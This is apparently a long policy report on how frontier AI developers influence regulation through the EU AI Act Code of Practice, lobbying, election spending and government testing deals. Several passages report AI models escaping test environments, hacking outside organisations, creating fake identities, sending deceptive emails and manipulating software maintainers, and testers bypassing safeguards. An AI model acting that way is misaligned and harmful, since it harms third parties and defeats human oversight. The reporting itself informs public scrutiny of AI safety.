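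Moving discrimination off the mandatory list is defensible, because much of it depends on how a customer uses a model and the Act already has separate rules for hiring software. But a biased model can pass its bias to every product built on it. Seven members of the European Parliament who had led the work on the Act thought the change did not reflect their law. They wrote to the Commission that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code partly met their objection. Its drafters seem to have responded to pressure from both sides, which suggests that the industry did not fully control the process.

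Political pressure on the Commission was also growing. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes how, after the Act passed, EU policy shifted toward cutting red tape and catching up with competitors. The US government sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code. In early 2025 the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

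Developers had further leverage because the Code was voluntary. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative said, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," and thought the drafters wanted to give companies just enough to get their signatures. An industry can bargain this way over any voluntary rule, even if the drafters run the meetings fairly.

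A dispute about energy disclosure shows the limits of that bargaining. Google had objected in its paper to disclosing in detail how much energy a model uses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code excuses developers from keeping this information in some circumstances, even though the Act requires them to keep it. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and has since asked the Commission to explain the difference (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the complaint is right, the exception can't protect a developer in court, because a voluntary code can't override the Act.

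### Who signed

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Code creates no new legal obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show that they comply some other way. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach.

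Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and could impose too many limits on developing frontier models. Its refusal shows that the companies' threats were not all bluff. It also suggests that the final Code still required something, since Meta would otherwise have had little reason to accept the bad publicity.

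Some of the companies that signed still had reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google wrote that the final version came closer than the original to supporting Europe's economic goals, but still risked slowing AI in Europe. Microsoft signed while calling for a simpler AI Act, according to CIO Dive (2025). *AI Act* (2025), a statement from the European arm of the trade group CCIA, said that the Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden".

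Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to judge on the Code by the same test as Google, because the investigators quoted lobbying papers from Google, Meta and Microsoft but none from Anthropic or OpenAI. Both were on the list for the developer workshops, whose minutes the other participants never saw. Anthropic may have argued there for stricter testing, or for something weaker than it supported in public. The Code therefore can't be used as evidence for the influence claim or against Anthropic.

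In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to give up most enforcement before harm occurs, partly because officials might require the wrong precautions. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for assessing or reducing systemic risks inadequately, before anyone is hurt. A year after the letter, Anthropic signed the Code, accepting detailed guidance on how to meet that duty. Signing wasn't an endorsement of the law, since Anthropic had to obey the Act anyway if it wanted European customers. But it has kept selling its models in Europe under a kind of enforcement it had asked California to avoid.

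### The campaign for delay

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models by two years. The Commission refused at the time, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Mistral signed the Code within weeks.

In November the Commission changed course on high-risk systems and proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, after industry and member states complained about the pace. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The package became law in July 2026. It delayed the rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys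 from August 2027 to August 2028.

LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations, and presents the overlap as a sign of their influence. This is weaker evidence than the identical sentences about discrimination, because manufacturers and governments across Europe also wanted a delay, and enforcing duties before companies could find out how to meet them would have been awkward. Even so, the technology companies had asked for more time and got at least a year.

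They did not get it for frontier models. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes. Legislators even gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role and banned more uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). With some exceptions, the Office now supervises products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one example. This suits OpenAI, which would rather deal with one regulator than 27 national ones, but it may suit the public too, since few national authorities can afford a staff of frontier AI specialists.

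### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of the rules, the Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the Commission's approach then as very cooperative. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

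During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. After these accidents, both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about signs that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

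By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic is thus one of the first two developers in line for an investigation, despite its reputation for caution. This counts against the idea that the industry has captured the AI Office, although the Office has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

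The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. After the Act was proposed in 2021, legislators added the exemption to protect scientific work. Some lawyers think it means the Act doesn't cover either incident. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code commits its signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, but it can't extend the Act, so the Commission would have to base that duty on the Act itself. Much may depend on whether the models that escaped, or closely related ones, were already on the market.

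If the companies win that argument, European law will have little power over one of the more dangerous periods in a model's development, when its developer is still finding out what it can do. The Commission will also have to keep relying on developers' own accounts of their tests. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check those accounts, because the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

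## What developers spend on lobbying and elections, and what it buys

Figures on lobbying in Washington also come from the companies themselves. Federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their spending every quarter. The reports show that spending by the newer AI companies has risen steeply from almost nothing in 2023, but they reveal little about what the companies wanted. In 2026, AI companies and their leaders also put much larger sums into elections, and some of that money went to candidates who favour stricter rules.

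### What lobbying reports count

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company reports its estimated lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000. It also lists its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to disclose which side of a bill it took, what wording it proposed, or how it divided its money between subjects. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying generally doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can visit senators without being listed as a lobbyist.

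Anthropic uses the Act's definitions, which cover only federal lobbying. Companies may instead choose tax-law definitions, which include some state lobbying, so two companies' totals are not strictly comparable. None of these definitions covers research grants, most public relations work or donations to super PACs, the political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

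The gap at state level is serious because the states have passed most of the AI laws. SOMO's *The United States* quotes Gordon, a supporter of a California bill on automated decisions, as describing about a hundred people lobbying at the Capitol in the last days of the 2025 session. By her count, half were there only to stop that bill. Companies also form political committees in the states. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) signed a California filing for a committee it sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which does not show up in federal lobbying reports.

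### The sums

OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023 and reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of that year. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and began filing its own reports in 2024. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use, spent about $600,000 between December 2022 and the end of 2023.

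The table shows what the companies then spent on lobbying, in millions of dollars, with three older technology companies for comparison. Most of the figures come from two analyses of lobbying filings published by Issue One, a political reform group: *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes Issue One reports. Anthropic's annual totals are the sums of its quarterly filings listed on Legilist, and OpenAI's 2024 total is the sum of its quarterly filings listed on the website Ithildin.

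| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.29 | 5.99 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about 15 | 16.62 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.2 |

Google reported spending $3.57 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Alphabet's total is higher because other parts of the group file separately.

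Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but in the second quarter it and OpenAI together spent only about half as much as Meta. The older companies also have many more lobbyists. Alphabet paid for 111 that quarter and Meta for 86. The six companies in the table had 324 lobbyists in total, 31 of whom worked for more than one of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

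POGO's totals are probably higher than the companies' own. It found that the three companies' spending had risen 23% since the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, but their filings total only $4.4 million. POGO probably also counted the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file. Legis1, for example, adds $1.02 million from such firms to $3.92 million from Anthropic's in-house team to reach $4.94 million. A company's own estimate should already include what it pays those firms, so adding the two can count the same money twice. POGO's growth rates are more reliable than its totals, since it presumably counted the same way each time.

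In the EU, companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in a public transparency register, usually as a range. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries for the digital industry and found a total of €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. These sums, like the American ones, cover everything the companies lobby on, from advertising to taxes.

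### What they lobbied on

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 lists a dozen numbered bills. Three concern exports of AI chips, three concern jobs, two concern military AI and two concern children's safety online. The others are an intelligence bill and one on threats to critical infrastructure. Anthropic also lobbied on energy, health care, defence procurement and distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Its lobbyists contacted Congress and the White House in the first quarter. In the second, they also contacted the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which restricted exports of some Anthropic models in June.

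The House draft on preemption came out that same June, but Anthropic's report doesn't name it. Work on it would fit under a general heading, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". That heading would also cover asking for a stricter or weaker bill, or circulating one's own draft, which Anthropic did before October.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, but no bills. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House that quarter, the same one in which President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but the report does not indicate what they said. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta lobbied on children's safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, according to Axios.

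Companies that report lobbying on the same subject may want opposite things. Nvidia and Anthropic both lobby on export controls, but Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic has publicly asked for tighter limits.

Anthropic's list has more on national security and on AI's effects on workers than Meta's or OpenAI's, but many of its subjects also matter to its own business. Chip controls slow Chinese competitors, limits on distillation protect its models from imitation, and procurement rules determine whether it can sell to the Pentagon. A careful developer may have sound public reasons for all of these positions. The filings can't show that Anthropic lobbies for stricter rules on itself. Evidence of that has to come from letters, draft bills and, since 2026, election money.

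Lobbyists for AI companies often describe their meetings as educating congressional staff about a fast-moving technology. Academics told the Associated Press that this gives them an edge over impartial policy groups, Sludge (2026) reports. They also face paid opponents such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies and spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Smaller AI companies are starting to lobby too. In *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, Oprysko (2026) found that Washington lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year before, and that over 100 of the clients were new to lobbying.

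### Super PACs for and against regulation

The election money is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The money came from very few people and firms. In April, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already put the technology industry's contributions at more than $190 million, so the two groups evidently counted different donors.

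| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Sums | $125 million planned for 2026 | $40 million from Anthropic, in two donations of $20 million |
| Aim | Elect supporters of lighter AI regulation | Elect supporters of AI safety rules |
| In the Bores race | Attacked Bores, who lost | Gave $3 million to a PAC backing Bores |

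Meta has its own super PACs, with about $65 million. Anthropic has a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it and can each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Anthropic announced its first $20 million donation in February, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it as a boost for the side opposing Leading the Future. Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July. The two donations total more than five times what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying from 2024 to June 2026.

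Brockman's donations are his own, so Leading the Future is not strictly an OpenAI project, although critics and reporters often link the two. The distinction matters less than it would for a junior employee, because Brockman is OpenAI's president. If he helps finance a campaign against new rules, legislators will reasonably wonder how sincere OpenAI is when it asks for them, as it did in September.

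In a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future ran attacks on Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Groups linked to Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort to support Bores. He lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, according to the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

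Lasher had advantages besides the industry's spending, including the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, so the result doesn't show that the industry bought the seat. Both sides also spent heavily, and the result is at least as good evidence that Anthropic's money couldn't guarantee a win as it is that Leading the Future's money could.

Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticised the original, stricter version of the RAISE Act, but groups that Anthropic helps finance then spent millions supporting its sponsor, Bores. A company that wanted only weak rules probably wouldn't have backed him, but one that wanted rules to hold back its competitors might have, and some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of this. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that a company gains from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Whether regulation has that effect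 depends on what the rules contain, which can't be inferred from a donation to a candidate.

By mid-September, Public First Action had spent roughly $100,000 on an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who had written that government oversight was essential. It had kept most of its money in reserve, enough to spend much more before November.

Opponents of regulation have more money than its supporters, but they don't have all of it, since Anthropic's $40 million is on the side of regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

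### Why cause is hard to see

Eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, by Issue One's count. That sum covered lobbying on every subject, and not all of the companies cared equally about AI. Issue One believes that the technology companies' lobbying that year "paid off", and gives Trump's December order against state AI laws as a leading example. But the Senate had already rejected a ban on such laws despite the companies' spending.

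Nvidia's 2025 looks more like a case of lobbying money that bought a policy change. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which sets companies' spending beside policy changes, notes that Nvidia's lobbying budget grew about sevenfold that year and that the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The paper describes big spenders as having gained from the shift in policy. But the threat to Nvidia's sales may instead have prompted the spending. A company whose largest foreign market is in danger will hire lobbyists whether or not they can help, and an administration that liked the sales for its own reasons might have allowed them anyway.

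Companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened, and this can make effective lobbying look useless or even counterproductive. Suppose 100 bills each have a 10% chance of passing, and companies ignore them. Another 100 each have a 60% chance, so companies lobby against them and cut the chance to 40%. About 10 of the ignored bills will pass, and about 40 of the lobbied ones. Someone who compared the two groups would find that bills passed four times as often when companies opposed them, even though the lobbying stopped about 20 bills.

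Spending on both sides also hides the effect of each side's money. If a developer's lobbyists lower a bill's chances by ten points and a safety group's lobbyists raise them by ten, the outcome looks the same as if neither had spent anything, even though either side would have been worse off not lobbying. This problem applies to the Bores race and to any AI bill on which Anthropic and Meta pay lobbyists on opposite sides.

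### What larger studies found

The largest study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues. To avoid studying only famous fights, they asked a sample of lobbyists, weighted toward the most active, about the issue each had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, which they followed from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and recorded each side's members and resources.

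Policy didn't change on about 60% of the issues, but when it did, it tended to change a lot. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is harmless. Rich and poor groups often fought on the same side, which weakened the link between a side's wealth and its success. Existing policy also reflects earlier contests, so an industry that won years ago may now need only to prevent change. For most of the period since 2023, American law put few duties on frontier AI developers, so a company that wanted no new law could win by waiting. Companies that wanted Congress to block state laws had the harder task of getting a law passed, and so far they have failed. A developer that supports a new safety law faces the same difficulty, so its failures are weak evidence that it didn't try.

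Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) tries to deal directly with the problem of spending on both sides. Kang collected data on all the federal energy legislation of 2007 and 2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on it. She built a model in which companies that would gain or lose from a policy each decide how much to spend, knowing that others are doing the same. She then used the data to estimate the model and work out how spending affected a policy's chances of being enacted, after accounting for companies' reasons for spending.

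She found that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy passed, yet the average return on the money was over 130%. The return was high because the policies were worth so much. Suppose that $1 million of lobbying raises the chance of a policy worth $1 billion to a company from 50% to 50.23%. The extra chance is worth $2.3 million to the company, which is $1.3 million more than it spent, a return of 130%.

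Kang's numbers cover one industry in one Congress and depend on her model of how companies decide what to spend. Energy companies can also estimate fairly well what a tax credit is worth, while a frontier developer can only guess what a testing law will cost. Still, her result explains how Baumgartner's 5% could be consistent with the industry's enthusiasm for lobbying, since a company can profit from lobbying Congress without controlling it.

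### Small sums and large stakes

OpenAI had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025, according to leaked documents described by The Deep Dive (2026). It spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying, about two cents for every $100 of revenue, and nearly 2,000 times as much on sales and marketing. Meta, which had about $200 billion in revenue, spent about one cent per $100 on federal lobbying.

These sums are also small compared with what the rules could cost. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would have been about $390 million for OpenAI based on its 2025 revenue, or about 130 times what the company spent on federal lobbying that year.

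In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies don't spend far more if policy is so cheap to buy. They looked at about 40 studies of campaign donations and votes in Congress. In three cases out of four, donations had no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They concluded that people mostly donate to take part in politics, much as they might give to a charity. But the paper predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to super PACs, and it is hard to explain a company's $20 million donation to an election group in this way.

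Low spending could also mean that companies get what they need by other means. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict that a developer can be useful to a senator's staff without a large budget if it can offer them a well-drafted bill. Lobbying totals mostly measure salaries and fees, and an hour of advice on a bill's definitions costs the same whether or not it changes the bill in a way that matters.

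Super PACs may have most of their influence on politicians they never spend money against. A member of Congress who saw Bores sponsor a safety law and then face a multimillion-dollar attack might decide not to pursue AI regulation, even if the attack didn't change the result of the race. Campaign Legal Center says that AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily on elections for several years to head off strict regulation. No one can count the bills that legislators chose not to introduce, so this deterrence would barely show up in voting records.

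Public First Action can reduce that fear by promising to support legislators who back safety rules. If it does, Anthropic's donations would help keep those rules on the agenda. But the rules' survival in Congress would then depend on continued donations from a company they would bind, and Anthropic could attach conditions to its donations or stop giving.

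## Advisory seats, testing agreements and moves between companies and government

Developers also work with government in ways that don't depend on lobbyists or donations. Their executives sit on advisory boards and testify to Congress, government staff test their models, and people move between company and government jobs. If giving careful developers a say improves oversight, these roles should have led companies to accept duties they weren't already performing.

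| Role | Who took part | Power over developers | Result | New for leading developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies at first | None | Eight public promises | Little, apart from work on marking AI-generated content |
| Homeland Security AI board, 2024 | 22 members, 13 of them company heads | None | Voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure | Very little |
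| Presidential science council, since March 2026 | Includes Meta's and Nvidia's chief executives | None | No binding duty | No |
| Testing agreements, since 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic first | Can't stop a release | Test reports and repaired flaws | Yes, government testing before release |
| Federal access framework, August 2026 | Large developers and security agencies | None on paper | Unpublished review process | Probably, limits on staff use during review |
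| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | "Morally binding" | Deadlines for teams, auditors and standards | Outside auditors, for some |

### Promises and advisory boards

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House, among other things, to test models with outside help before release, protect unreleased models against theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The promises set no standard for the tests and no penalty for skipping them. OpenAI had already had outside experts look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it that March, so its promise on testing mostly committed it to what it was already doing.

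The voluntary commitments still influenced regulation. In October 2023, President Biden made part of them mandatory by ordering developers to report their safety tests to the government if a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. California later used the same threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by then OpenAI had also used the commitments as an argument against SB 1047 in its letter opposing the bill.

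The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board came closest to giving developers a seat beside government. When Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced it in April 2024, its members included Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Civil rights leaders, academics and public officials held most of the other seats. Mayorkas left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

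The board could only advise. In November 2024, the department published guidance it had developed with the board, which recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities and that operators of power grids and other infrastructure monitor the AI they use. The leading developers had promised a year earlier to do most of what the guidance asked of them. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees. It's hard to call this capture, because the board had no rule to weaken, and it's equally weak evidence that developers influenced regulation.

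Presidential councils have had a similar role. The National AI Advisory Committee, whose first members in 2022 included Anthropic's Jack Clark and Google's James Manyika, wrote reports that no company had to follow. Since March 2026, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. This council may soon have more influence. Trump's AI task force agreed in October to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the council writes it, leaders of companies that build and equip frontier models will help define the risks that the government considers regulating.

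### Testimony

Testifying before Congress gives witnesses a chance to set the agenda, even though they have no vote. Leach analysed 15 hours of testimony from the six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values.

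Some of the evidence is good. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

Another example doesn't show a senator borrowing language from an executive. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the opening hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Both may have picked it up elsewhere, since senators and executives read the same newspapers.

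The witnesses were also more varied than the study suggests in describing them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Its appendix lists eight of the 21 as industry and another five as having past or partial ties to it. Only Altman and Amodei ran frontier developers. The witnesses at the last hearing were critics, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee.

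The hearings produced no law, but in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced models, close to what Altman had requested in May. The proposal fits Leach's argument that senators ruled out slowing AI down and discussed only how to manage it. It fits less well with the idea that industry persuaded them to regulate lightly, since IBM's witness had asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

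### How the testing agreements work

Testing agreements have produced much more than the advisory boards have. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and let it work with its British counterpart to advise the companies on safety improvements.

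The two institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 late that year. They measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published joint reports. Neither institute can stop a release, so if the testers find something alarming, they tell the developer, which decides what to do. The British institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

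The agreements give testers access that ordinary customers don't have. In 2025 Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of its safeguards before deploying them, along with information about how they worked. The testers found a general way around the safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system. CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another trick could have taken over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

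Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the British institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the count doesn't show how often the released products would do this. But an outsider using those products with the safeguards on would probably not have discovered how the models tended to behave without them.

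Publication rules matter because a company can choose which results to repeat. The British institute announced the 19 actions itself, but the public learned CAISI's opinion of Anthropic's newest safeguards from Anthropic. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the testers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but Anthropic would have had little reason to quote a poor result.

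This supports part of the influence claim, since willing developers gave the government knowledge it couldn't easily have obtained otherwise. But a law could require the same access and also let the testers publish without permission and delay a release if they found a serious problem.

### The June order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have turned early access into a wider system. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony. Trump signed a version on 2 June. BGR calls it scaled back and Lennett calls the two versions nearly identical, so it is unclear how much Sacks's intervention changed the order.

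The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and could help choose those partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

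Developers therefore had a formal role in designing their own oversight. The order was also limited to hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The requirement showed that "voluntary" might mean little in practice. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to GovConWire, Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

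Cybersecurity Dive reports that the department acted after Amazon warned the government that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, but also builds competing ones. Anthropic replied that less powerful models had the same weakness, and a group of cybersecurity experts agreed. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed Anthropic's response to the problem.

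Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions on its models. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said would block the reported technique 99.9% of the time, though the classifier would also refuse more harmless coding requests, as CyberScoop notes. The company also made four commitments to the government, including one to expand access to its models before release. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the restriction began.

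Anthropic had let the Commerce Department's testers examine its models for nearly two years and had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, but officials still shut off its best products. It is hard to argue from this episode that the company had captured the department. Access did help afterwards, because senior officials were willing to meet Anthropic's executives, but they would probably have met executives from any American company that investors valued at more than $900 billion.

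Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that safety was not the main reason. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military uses of Claude, and the article calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system. OpenAI also came under government pressure, even though its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that because of this pressure it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. It objected to making this "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

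OpenAI's closer relations with the president didn't spare it from government intervention, though it was treated more gently than Anthropic. Officials asked OpenAI to limit a model it hadn't yet released, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers were using. The feud may explain the difference, and so may Amazon's report of a specific flaw in Fable.

The withdrawal also won more concessions from a developer than the advisory boards ever had. Anthropic accepted a stricter safeguard and wider government access within three weeks, because it couldn't sell its models until it did. It is less clear whether the public gained, since the classifier also hinders people who use Fable to defend their systems. If officials can remove a product without publishing a standard, every developer has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which makes private access more valuable and public criticism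 riskier.

### An unpublished framework

On 4 August, the White House presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. People familiar with the process told Nolan that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and that nobody had clearly defined either condition. It appears not to cover models that anyone can download.

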